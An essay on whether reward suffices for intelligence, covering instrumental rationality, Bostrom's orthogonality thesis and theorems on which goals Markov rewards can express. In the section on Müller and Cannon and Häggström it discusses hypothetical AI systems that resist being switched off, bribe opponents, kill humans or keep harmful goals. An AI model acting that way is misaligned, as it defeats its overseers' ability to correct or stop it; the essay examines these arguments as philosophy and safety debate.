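Biologists have had a similar argument about adaptation. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues who assumed that every feature of an organism evolved for some purpose. As Roitblat recounts in TechTalks, they compared such features to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces between its arches. The spandrels exist only because arches leave gaps, but they are so finely decorated that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them.

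One of their examples is a theory that the Aztecs practised human sacrifice because they were short of meat. If so, one would expect them to have used the bodies efficiently and fed the hungry. But only privileged people, who already had enough food, ate the victims, and they ate only certain parts. The theory was testable because it specified a particular benefit, whereas no evidence could have refuted the claim that sacrifice must have had some benefit.

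The reward-is-enough hypothesis could also be partly wrong because of spandrels. An ability might be a by-product of others and bring no reward of its own. For instance, people can solve cryptic crosswords presumably because they have language and memory, not because their ancestors needed to. If many of the abilities we call intelligent were like this, they wouldn't exist in the service of reward, although an agent that maximised reward might still have them. Silver and colleagues allow for some by-products, since they claim to explain "most if not all" abilities.

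### The hypothesis as a research programme

Another defence is that such ideas are meant to guide research and needn't be testable themselves. Abel and colleagues say something like this about the reward hypothesis in their 2024 paper on dogmas. They write that it was originally meant to organise thinking about goals, as the expected utility hypothesis had done, and that it "seeded the research program" that led to many of the field's best-known algorithms and applications.

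This is a reasonable defence of the reward hypothesis, because a notation can be useful without being true or false. Treating goals as reward lets researchers state a chess problem and a robot-walking problem in the same form and try the same algorithm on both.

The defence is weaker for the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Silver and colleagues offer the hypothesis as an explanation of why animals have their abilities and, together with the learning conjecture, as a pathway to artificial general intelligence. If it is only a guide to research, it doesn't explain why squirrels have memories, and it gives no reason to expect that an agent trained on reward will learn to talk. *Reward is not enough* denies that it is even a helpful guide.

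The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging research programmes by whether their supporters predict new facts or only adjust the theory after each surprise. By that measure, AlphaZero's unexpected openings count in favour of the programme, but a reward for lever-pressing that someone adds after watching the rats does not. Even a good record would need to be compared with those of rival programmes. Without using reward, researchers who trained models to predict text also got abilities that nobody had specified, such as translation and arithmetic.

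## Whether intelligence includes reasoning about ends

By McCarthy's definition, a chess program that wins more games is more intelligent, whether or not chess is worth playing. Definitions based on reward also take the goal as given. But people also reason about what to want, and many would count doing so well as a sign of intelligence. If they are right, McCarthy's definition omits part of intelligence.

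Philosophers call the opposite view instrumentalism. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the doctrine that only our choice of means, not our ends, can be more or less rational. He allows one exception, when holding an end affects how far we attain our ends.

### Hume, Simon and Bostrom

David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he called reason "the slave of the passions". He thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it depended on a false belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, someone wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that contains petrol. Reason can correct the wish to drink from that bottle, but on Hume's view it cannot determine whether the person should want gin.

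Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, called reason "wholly instrumental" in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983; quoted in Smus, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*). He argues for this in another passage, which opens Spender's *Simon and Knight* (2024). To choose an action by reasoning, a person needs facts about the world and values to achieve. Anyone who tries to justify those values by logic has to assume further values, which need justifying too. A violinist, for example, practises scales to play better, and wants to play better to get into an orchestra. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach something she wants for no further reason.

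In an exercise reprinted in IWP Books' *An Exercise for Sharpening One's Thinking* (2022), Simon also suggested reading Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as though preparing to debate it. Most readers would dispute many of Hitler's "facts", but Simon wanted them to see how facts, values and emotions interact, and how little reasoning can do in isolation.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applied a similar idea to machines. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals that it pursues for their own sake. On this view, an agent could be far more intelligent than any person and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

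Bostrom qualifies the thesis with the words "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis doesn't require Hume to be right. Even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a highly intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might never acquire those beliefs.

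Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that even if Parfit is right, the man could be an excellent planner, who might, for instance, schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays.

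Given this meaning of intelligence, the thesis is hard to deny, because a method of finding good plans can serve almost any goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as mathematical ideals and as physical systems. But the thesis doesn't show that Bostrom's meaning is the right one. He chose it to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can be powerful whether or not its goals are sensible. The thesis also doesn't imply which goals such systems are likely to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people sometimes infer that hostile AI is likely from the claim that it is possible.

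### A good life in music

Suppose a cellist wants "a good life in music" and has three job offers. An orchestra would pay her £40,000 a year for 130 concerts of music that other people choose. A string quartet would pay £24,000 for 60 concerts, and she would choose the music with the other three players. A school would pay £34,000 for teaching, with a few concerts on the side. She should join the orchestra if she wants money or concerts, or the quartet if she wants control over what she plays. A planning program could work out how to keep any of these jobs, but it couldn't determine which one achieves her goal until someone decided what counts as a good life in music.

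She used to think it meant being admired as a soloist. When she thinks back over the concerts she has enjoyed most, she notices that nearly all were chamber music. She then teaches for a month and finds that her pupils' progress matters to her more than she expected. She decides that a good life in music is one spent making music closely with a few other people, so she joins the quartet and teaches one day a week.

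Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means, not ends, as a doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. Kolnai (1962) took the opposite view in *Deliberation is of Ends*. Wiggins (1980) argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* that Aristotle's own idea of choice was broader and included choosing between different specifications of an end. On this reading, the cellist is mainly looking for the best description of what she wants, and she can't look for means until she has one.

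The quartet would be part of a good life in music, not a means to it in the way that a new bow is a means to a better sound. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, calls such a part a constitutive end and gives the example of someone who runs two miles to get some exercise. The run is itself the exercise, not a cause of it.

Henry Richardson argued that we can reason about even our most basic ends in this way. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, defends choosing the specification of an end that fits best with everything else one cares about, and Richardson (1994) developed this into a full theory. It offers a way out of Simon's regress. Simon assumed that justification runs only from ends to means. If ends can also support one another, as the cellist's love of chamber music and her pleasure in teaching do, no single end has to support all the rest.

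Even practical planners have to specify ends. *Ends and Means in Planning* notes that a vague end may have to be made specific before it can guide a choice, and that an end includes things people aren't actively seeking but don't want to lose. It mentions a man who got the rats out of his cellar by burning down the house, which he had not thought to say he wanted to keep.

Simon came to describe goals in much the same way. In his 1991 autobiography, quoted in This Could Be Important's *Herbert Simon*, he wrote that our goals are often vague and "do not guide the search so much as emerge from it". The cellist still needs some values to begin with, so this doesn't contradict his argument about the regress. But it means that the order in his 1983 book, with values first and reasoning afterwards, describes her thinking poorly.

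### Whether ends need a justification

Christine Korsgaard objects that instrumental reason isn't sufficient by itself. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997), she argues that nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless there are also some ends they are required to have.

Suppose the cellist wants to pass an audition but watches television all evening instead of practising. A friend calls this irrational. If her ends are simply whatever she goes after, the friend is wrong, because that evening she was after entertainment and found an effective means to it. To say that she failed, we need an end that has some authority over her even while she ignores it. Merely adopting a goal doesn't seem to give it that authority. As Raz puts it in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, a murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by making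 it his goal to kill him.

Korsgaard's argument about what people ought to do is strong, but it doesn't conflict with McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which is about what they can do. A poisoner who finds an undetectable poison has shown some ability to achieve his goal, whether or not he had any reason to pursue it.

Part of her argument does apply to McCarthy. We can use his definition to distinguish a good planner from a bad one only if the system has a goal it could fail to achieve. But the goal doesn't have to be justified. An owner who wants a room at 20 degrees can measure how well a thermostat works without proving that 20 is the right temperature.

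### Müller and Cannon's objection and Häggström's reply

Bostrom's thesis is also a premise in a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, state it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

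They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. In the first premise it has to mean general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it, because a system that is merely good at one task would not escape our control. In the second it has to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. A generally intelligent agent could also reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.

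Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes and may decide to lose one battle in order to win the war. They then consider a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI suppose that such a program could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. An ordinary Go program can't consider any of this, because it has no information about anything outside the game. But if a program can think about banks and power supplies, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it can't think about its own goal.

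They consider two ways of repairing the argument. One is to assume that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to find out by reflecting. The other is to assume that an AI might see that its goal is wrong and still not be motivated to change it. They think both assumptions would need a defence that nobody has given. They don't conclude that AI is safe, since a capable instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

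In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. The general fits this view well, because she gives up the battle to win the war and never questions the war itself in the example.

His answer about the Go program depends on what it means for a thought to be "accessible". A superintelligent program could certainly consider the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility". But if "negative utility" means winning fewer games, the sentence is false, and intelligence helps an agent avoid false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the phrase means more suffering, the program may well conclude that killing everyone would cause it. It would still go ahead, because its goal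 is to win at Go, not to prevent suffering.

Häggström gives a similar account of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. He imagines it considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from each, and it will usually make more if it keeps its current goal, so it does. An exception would be if a stronger AI threatened to smash it and destroy every paperclip it could find, but offered to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it adopted the new goal. It would then switch because doing so would result in more paperclips. Bostrom mentions a more ordinary exception, in which an agent comes to value promise-keeping for its own sake so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

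Häggström has the better case on whether the argument is valid. An agent that can reflect on its goals may still keep them. Bostrom's thesis requires only that some very intelligent agent might do so, which is compatible with Müller and Cannon's point that people sometimes revise their goals. To defeat the argument, Müller and Cannon would need to show that intelligence leads nearly every agent to harmless goals.

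According to Häggström, that would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them would make it act on them. He doubts all this but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all this were true, people might not be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing them with something happier.

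Häggström's reply is weaker on what happens when an agent changes its mind. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that its goal would then always have been to maximise paperclips only until it found something worthier. He admits "a bit of circularity" in this answer, because it assumes that agents have stable final goals, which is part of what he is defending.

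### Three instrumental answers

An instrumentalist could likewise say that the cellist gave up her dream of being a soloist because the change served a higher goal. Schmidtz offers the most careful version of this argument. He imagines Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career and chooses surgery. The choice serves that wish, but once she has made it, she may pursue surgery for its own sake. Her earlier wish then disappears because she has fulfilled it. So a person's reason for *choosing* a final end can differ from her reason for *pursuing* it.

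This explains why the cellist should settle on something, but not why she should settle on the quartet, since the school would also give her a career. Schmidtz adds that we judge possible ends by other ends we never chose, such as surviving and being good at what we do. He also suggests that reasons can form a circle: finding things to live for helps us survive, and surviving lets us pursue them. But playing solo, teaching and playing in the quartet could each give the cellist something to live for.

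The instrumentalist might therefore name a more specific higher goal, such as fulfilment. But fulfilment could explain any choice. If the cellist had joined the orchestra, we could have said that she found fulfilment there, just as we can find a reward that fits any behaviour. A higher goal explains her choice only if we can identify it independently of that choice. Suppose we say that she has always wanted companionship. Then she should lose interest in the quartet if the other players start recording their parts separately. If she is just as happy, we were wrong about her goal.

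Another answer is that she made her goals coherent. Bostrom allows that people may change some final goals to reduce inconsistencies among them. Suppose the cellist wanted a solo career that would take her away 200 nights a year, and also wanted to put her son to bed most nights. She would be home only 165 nights, less than half the year, so she can't have both. Noticing this conflict takes computation, and resolving it will help her achieve more of what she wants, so McCarthy's definition can include both steps.

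But she could restore coherence by giving up either goal. Choosing between them is an ordinary calculation if she already knows how much each matters to her, but if she is still deciding that, coherence doesn't determine the answer. Having only one goal isn't incoherent either, and the paperclip maximiser is as coherent as an agent can be. Richardson's idea of fit has a similar problem if two different lives fit equally well with everything else she cares about.

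The instrumentalist can also say that choosing ends well is wisdom and not intelligence. Bostrom does something like this when he leaves open whether Parfit's man is irrational. The distinction is useful because it lets us call a poisoner intelligent without praising him. It also makes the dispute with Müller and Cannon partly about words, since the paperclip maximiser would be just as dangerous if we refused to call it intelligent.

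However, most of what the cellist did would count as intelligence. She remembered which concerts she had enjoyed, tried out teaching and predicted what each job would be like, and she would need the same abilities to plan a tour. Only the last step, preferring one life to another once she knows what both would involve, would count as wisdom.

Fehige's account of ends would reduce even that. He suggests, roughly, that something is dear to a person if fully picturing it would please her. The cellist could then be wrong about her own ends, and could correct herself by picturing life on the road more vividly. An instrumentalist who accepts this can count nearly all of the cellist's deliberation as finding out what she already wanted. But on this account, someone who would be delighted by a rival's ruin also has that ruin as an end, and Korsgaard would deny that his delight gives him any reason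 to bring it about.

Specifying ends is also an ordinary means when one agent works for another. Suppose the cellist asks a careers adviser to help her find a good life in music. The adviser's goal is to help her get what she wants, and he can't achieve it without working out what that is. If he just found her the job with the most concerts, he would make the same mistake as the man with the rats. The assistants that Silver and Sutton imagine would likewise have to turn a request such as "get me fitter" into a reward. Under McCarthy's definition, an adviser's skill at understanding a vague goal therefore counts as intelligence, but it would count just as much if his client's goal were to ruin a rival.

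## What theorems show about the goals a single number can express

To give a reinforcement learning agent a goal, we have to write it as a reward, and for some goals no suitable reward exists, even when we know exactly what we want. Any single policy maximises some reward, but a goal usually allows several policies and ranks some failures as worse than others. Someone who wants a clean floor, for example, will accept many routes round the room, and would rather the robot stood idle than drove into a pond.

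### Three kinds of task

In their 2021 paper on Markov reward, Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who responds only to reward. Alice might think of the task in any of three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies, any of which will do
- as an ordering of policies, from excellent to terrible
- as an ordering of trajectories, which are records of states and actions over a fixed number of steps. For example, she might want Bob to reach a goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a halfway point within 20.

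A reward expresses the task if the returns are in the order Alice wants. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, those policies must all have the same return, and every other policy must have a lower one. Abel and colleagues proved that for each kind of task there are cases that no Markov reward can express, and an example with two states and two actions is enough to show why.

### Soup and salad

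A café serves lunch and dinner every day. A program chooses soup or salad for each meal, and its state contains only which meal comes next. The owner wants one soup and one salad a day, in either order.

A Markov reward must assign a fixed number to each dish at each meal. Suppose soup and salad earn $a$ and $b$ at lunch, and $c$ and $d$ at dinner.

| Lunch | Dinner | Acceptable? | Reward per day |
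|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Salad | Yes | $a+d$ |
| Salad | Soup | Yes | $b+c$ |
| Soup | Soup | No | $a+c$ |
| Salad | Salad | No | $b+d$ |

The two acceptable menus have the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones, $a+b+c+d$, so the acceptable menus can't both get more than both unacceptable ones. The owner could give a reward of 1 for soup at lunch and 1 for salad at dinner, but then the other acceptable menu would get nothing and come last. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks the dinner reward by the same factor whatever the program serves.

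Alice could let the acceptable policies have different returns, as long as they all beat the rest. This weaker standard makes more tasks expressible. Suppose the owner only wants to avoid salad twice in a day. If soup earns 1 and salad 0, soup twice earns 2, the mixed menus earn 1 and salad twice earns 0, which meets the weaker standard. No reward can meet the stricter standard, which requires the three acceptable menus to tie. If soup twice ties with soup then salad, the two dishes must earn the same at dinner. If soup twice also ties with salad then soup, they must earn the same at lunch, so salad twice ties as well. The original soup-and-salad task fails by either standard.

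Some environments contain no such task. If there is only one state, Alice can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) overstates the 2021 theorem by informally restating it as though it covered every finite environment.

### Telling which tasks are expressible

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that there is none. It first calculates how often each policy would take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight if there is a discount. A policy's return is the sum of those frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards, so "this policy must beat that one" becomes a linear inequality, like $a+d>a+c$ in the café. The algorithm then applies linear programming, a standard technique for solving systems of such inequalities.

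If the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them by a single action. Any worse policy can be improved one action at a time until it becomes acceptable, and just before the last change it must be one of these single-action variants. The running time grows modestly with the length of Alice's list of policies, but the list may be enormous, since even the robot with 20 situations has over a trillion policies.

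Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, reward could not express some of the sets, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples. The share that reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. That fits the café, where the two acceptable menus have nothing in common. But people don't choose their goals at random, and a random set of policies may be much stranger than anything an owner would ask for.

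"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also proves that a task may be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward expressing it in all of them. Alice, who designs the reward, may therefore need to know which environment Bob, the learning agent, will act in before she can choose his reward.

### What memory adds and what it costs

The café's problem is solved if the program's state at dinner includes what it served at lunch. The owner can then give a reward of 1 for a dinner that differs from lunch and 0 for everything else. This reward is Markov on the larger state, and it gives both acceptable menus a total of 1 a day and the others 0.

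Remembering one dish takes little memory, but the number of possible records grows quickly as the program remembers more meals. If the menu has 20 dishes and the owner cares about the last four meals, there are 160,000 possible records. A program that remembered every choice between soup and salad for 30 days would have to distinguish about 10<sup>18</sup> histories. It would never encounter most of them, so it could not learn what to do in each one separately. Abel and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for studying Markov rewards.

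A designer can often keep the memory small by storing only what the task needs. A reward machine does this with a short list of stages, such as "soup served, salad still to come", and a rule for moving between them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can't, in an environment much like the café. It also shows that other ways of writing goals can't express some orderings. For instance, a long-run average isn't affected by anything that happens only once, so it can't express some orderings that an ordinary Markov reward can.

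### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues investigate exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as preferences over histories and over gambles that lead to different histories with given probabilities. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the histories it leads to are always preferable.

Their theorem has five conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, stated four of them in the 1940s.

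*Completeness* requires that, for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. The cellist choosing between an orchestra and a quartet might do neither. If she thought the two jobs equally good, an extra £100 a year from the orchestra would make her choose it, but it probably wouldn't. In their 2024 paper on dogmas, Abel and colleagues discuss the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that have no common measure, such as happiness and justice. Chang notes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length. Abel and colleagues ask how we could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and they recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals.

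This condition may be less of a problem for a designer than for a theory of value. A reward has to rank the two jobs somehow, which adds a judgment the cellist hasn't made, but it can still be consistent with all the judgments she has made. An agent that picked the orchestra for her would not have chosen something she considered worse.

*Transitivity* excludes preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose someone compares flats by rent, size and distance from work, and prefers whichever wins on more counts. From best to worst, the flats rank A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on size; and C, A, B on distance. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No scores for the three flats can match these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) allows such circles by replacing the reward with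 a margin, which measures how strongly one state and action is preferable to another.

*Independence* means that if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when both carry the same chance of being replaced by some third outcome. Limits on averages break this condition. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot wants as many deliveries as possible, with no more than one scratched parcel a day on average. A fast route delivers 10 parcels and scratches 2, and a slow route delivers 6 and scratches none. She prefers the slow route because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose that, whichever route she chooses, there is a 50% chance that the robot has to stay at home. She now prefers the fast route, because it averages 5 deliveries and 1 scratched parcel, which is within the limit, while the slow route averages only 3 deliveries.

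Bowling and colleagues point out that such goals can lead to odd changes of mind. Suppose the owner plans on the fast route and then learns that the robot can go out after all. The average for the day goes up to 2 scratches, so she now wants the slow route. She has changed her mind because of something that might have happened but didn't, which is a good reason to doubt that she has stated her goal correctly. If she really minds scratches, she could set a penalty for each one, and that goal would satisfy independence.

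How widely independence should apply is also debatable. If it applies to every gamble, an agent never gains by tossing a coin to choose between two options, but many learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), such bonuses can follow from the axioms if independence covers only the environment's randomness and not the agent's own.

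*Continuity* requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An owner who won't accept any risk of injury in return for a cleaner house breaks this condition. She prefers a clean house to a dirty one and a dirty one to an injury, but even a one-in-a-billion chance of injury makes the gamble worse for her than the dirty house.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that such an owner needs two numbers, compared in strict order. The agent first maximises the probability of safety and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic ordering, after the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter and then their second. Much of the usual theory still holds. With enough discounting, some policy that needs neither memory nor randomness is best from every starting state. Such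 a policy is not guaranteed to exist for goals with limits on averages.

If the designer knows the building, one number can often do the same job. Suppose every unsafe route carries at least a 1-in-1,000 risk of injury, the safest route carries none, and no shortcut is worth more than 100 points. A penalty of 200,000 points for an injury gives every unsafe route an expected penalty of at least 200 points, so the robot avoids them all. But in another building, a shortcut worth 100 points might carry a one-in-a-million risk. Its expected penalty would be only 0.2 points, so the robot would take it. Shakerinava and colleagues agree that a simpler reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. An owner who refused every risk of injury could never let the robot carry a hot drink, and Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice.

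Bowling and colleagues' own condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, limits how a preference between two possible futures can change when the same experience is put in front of both. Its strength may stay the same or shrink, by a factor that depends only on that experience, but the preference must not grow stronger or reverse. The café owner breaks this condition. She prefers salad for dinner after soup for lunch, and soup after salad, so at least one of the lunches must reverse the preference she would have had without it.

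### The theorem

If preferences meet the first four conditions, then by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and the better of two gambles is the one with the higher expected utility. We can turn these utilities into rewards by giving the agent, at every step, the amount by which that step raises the utility of its history. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

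The condition on time removes this dependence. Write $t\cdot h$ for the history in which experience $t$ comes first and $h$ follows. For any two futures $A$ and $B$, the condition says that

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a number from 0 to 1. Let $B$ be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and define $r(t)$ as the utility of $t$ alone. The equation becomes

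$$u(t\cdot A)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if they can be expressed as a reward for the present experience plus a discounted value for what follows.

The discount may differ from one experience to the next. At the end of a game it can be 0, since nothing afterwards counts. The preferences determine the discount, so a designer who picks 0.99 because it is customary may be changing the goal. Neither the preferences nor the theorem depends on a particular environment, so the same reward remains correct in any environment.

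### Objectives that conflict

*Scalar reward is not enough* argues that most agents have several objectives, so reward should be a vector, a list with one number for each objective, rather than a single number. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

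Weighted sums can never select some compromises. Suppose a care robot visits two patients at opposite ends of a town. In a day it can give one patient 10 hours of care and the other none, or spend time travelling and give them 4 hours each. With a weight of one half on each patient's hours, neglecting one patient scores 5 and the even split scores 4. Unequal weights raise the score for neglecting the patient with the lower weight, while the even split still scores 4. No weighting therefore selects the even split, which most families would choose.

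But a single number can select the even split if the number isn't a weighted sum. At the end of each day, the hospital could give the robot a reward equal to the hours received by the patient who got fewer. The reward would be 4 for the even split and 0 for the alternatives. The robot's state would have to record the hours each patient has received so far, which is the same remedy as in the café.

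Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider goals that depend on an agent's expected return for each of several rewards. They prove that, without such a change of state, a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as one of these goals only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does so too. Except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express strict priorities among the rewards, maximising the lowest return, maximising the number of returns that reach a threshold, or maximising one return while keeping another above a minimum.

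But expected returns can be a poor way to state these goals. A robot that tossed a coin each morning and spent the day with one patient would give each of them 5 hours on average. It would beat the robot that gave each patient 4 hours every day under Skalse and Abate's version of "maximise the worst". The hospital presumably cares about what happens each day, and its end-of-day payment reflects that.

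A vector of rewards can also replace memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of policies without randomness, some vector of Markov rewards picks out that set. The café owner could count soups and salads separately and require an average of at least one of each per day. Among fixed menus, only the two acceptable ones pass. However, a program that tosses a coin each morning and serves the same dish twice also passes. Bowling and colleagues observe more generally that gaining this expressive power means breaking at least one of their conditions. Here it is independence, since two menus that each fail the test pass it when mixed.

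The 2021 paper defended a single cumulative reward as the general problem, with multiple objectives as a special case. *Scalar reward is not enough* argues that vector rewards are more general, because a single number is a vector of length one. That is true of the notation, but it doesn't settle whether an agent needs vector rewards. Their practical advantages are more convincing, since an agent that learns about each objective separately can change its behaviour at once when the objectives' importance changes. *LEMUR* (2026) applies this idea to human feedback, learning a separate reward from each stream of feedback and training a set of policies that make different trade-offs.

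Having many drives doesn't by itself rule out a single number either. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticises the reward hypothesis, but it grants that a fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number, and that the state can record which matters more at the moment. It objects that some drives set a minimum to satisfy, not a quantity to maximise. That objection holds only for some minimums. A reward can express a minimum blood sugar level by giving 1 for every hour that an animal's level is high enough, but it can't express a demand that the animal survive the winter with a probability of at least 95% and, beyond that, have as many young as possible.

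### Risk and possibility

Silver and colleagues' claim about attitudes to risk also depends on what the state includes. Skalse and Abate assume a fixed discount of at least 0.5 and prove that if two rewards rank every possible trajectory the same way, their returns can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. So a designer who starts from a reward that measures money can't make the agent cautious by finding another reward whose return is, say, the logarithm of the money.

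Bowling and colleagues' variable discount can express one kind of caution. Suppose an agent scores 0 or 1 at each step, and a total score of $G$ has utility $1-2^{-G}$, so totals of 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. We can produce exactly these values by giving a reward of 0.5 for each step that scores 1 and halving all later rewards, while a step that scores 0 gives no reward and leaves later rewards unchanged. The agent then prefers a certain total of 1, with utility 0.5, to an even chance of 0 or 2, with expected utility 0.375.

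This agent is equally cautious however much it has earned. A tenant who refuses all gambles until she has the rent, and then enjoys a bet, has preferences that depend on her running total. A reward can express those preferences only if the state includes that total, so Silver and colleagues' claim holds for her only if her agent can remember how much it has earned.

Skalse and Abate also study goals about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to get back to the start". In any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the others. But no single reward works in every environment, because a door that locks behind a robot in one building may stay open in the next. So the designer would have to know the building in advance, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

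Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because agents in complex environments seldom find the best one. This argument is strong for designers, since a reward that correctly identifies only the best policy may lead a partly trained robot into danger.

### What the 2021 claim needs

These theorems show that the reward hypothesis is true for preferences that meet Bowling and colleagues' five conditions, but false for Markov rewards if it is meant to cover every preference someone could have. The argument that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI combines this hypothesis with McCarthy's definition, so it is sound only for goals that meet those conditions.

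The reward-is-enough hypothesis needs much less, only that maximizing some rewards requires the abilities that make up intelligence. Suppose the café's owner stops trying to reward variety and instead rewards the program according to the day's takings. Customers who had soup at lunch buy less of it at dinner, so takings are higher if the program remembers what it served and offers something else. The program learns to vary the menu because this raises the takings, although no reward for individual dishes could have expressed that goal directly. Earlier dishes now affect the reward through the customers' appetites, as they did before through the extra memory.

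General intelligence is a harder case because it has to cover varied goals, some of which may violate the theorems' conditions. An agent trained on one reward might still learn to pursue such a goal when someone asks it to, just as an employee who works for money can follow a strict safety rule, but the theorems don't show that it would.

A critic who wanted to use these results against the 2021 claim would have to find an ability that is useful only to agents whose goals no reward can express. Strict priorities don't seem to provide an example. A robot that refuses all risk of injury has to recognise danger, estimate probabilities and plan a way round it, and so does a robot that assigns injury a very large penalty.

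## Experiments on where reward functions come from

A reward that expresses a goal perfectly can still be a poor one to learn from. A robot rewarded only for reaching a dock at the far end of a building gets no reward until it happens to arrive, so it may wander for days without learning anything. Its owner might get better results by also rewarding it for entering new rooms, even though she doesn't care about them. Researchers have tested this idea by searching through thousands of rewards for the one that works best.

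### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two jobs that a single number usually does. One number, which they call fitness by analogy with an animal's reproductive success, judges the agent's whole life. Another, the reward, guides its learning from step to step. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average. In the notation of Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), slightly simplified, the best reward is

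$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, including its way of learning, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the designer could give it. $E$ is an environment drawn at random from a distribution $P$, and $\langle A(r),E\rangle$ is the agent living in that environment with reward $r$. $h$ is the history of one such life, and $F(h)$ is its fitness. The two $\mathbb{E}$ symbols average over environments and over chance events within a life, and "arg max" picks the reward with the highest average fitness.

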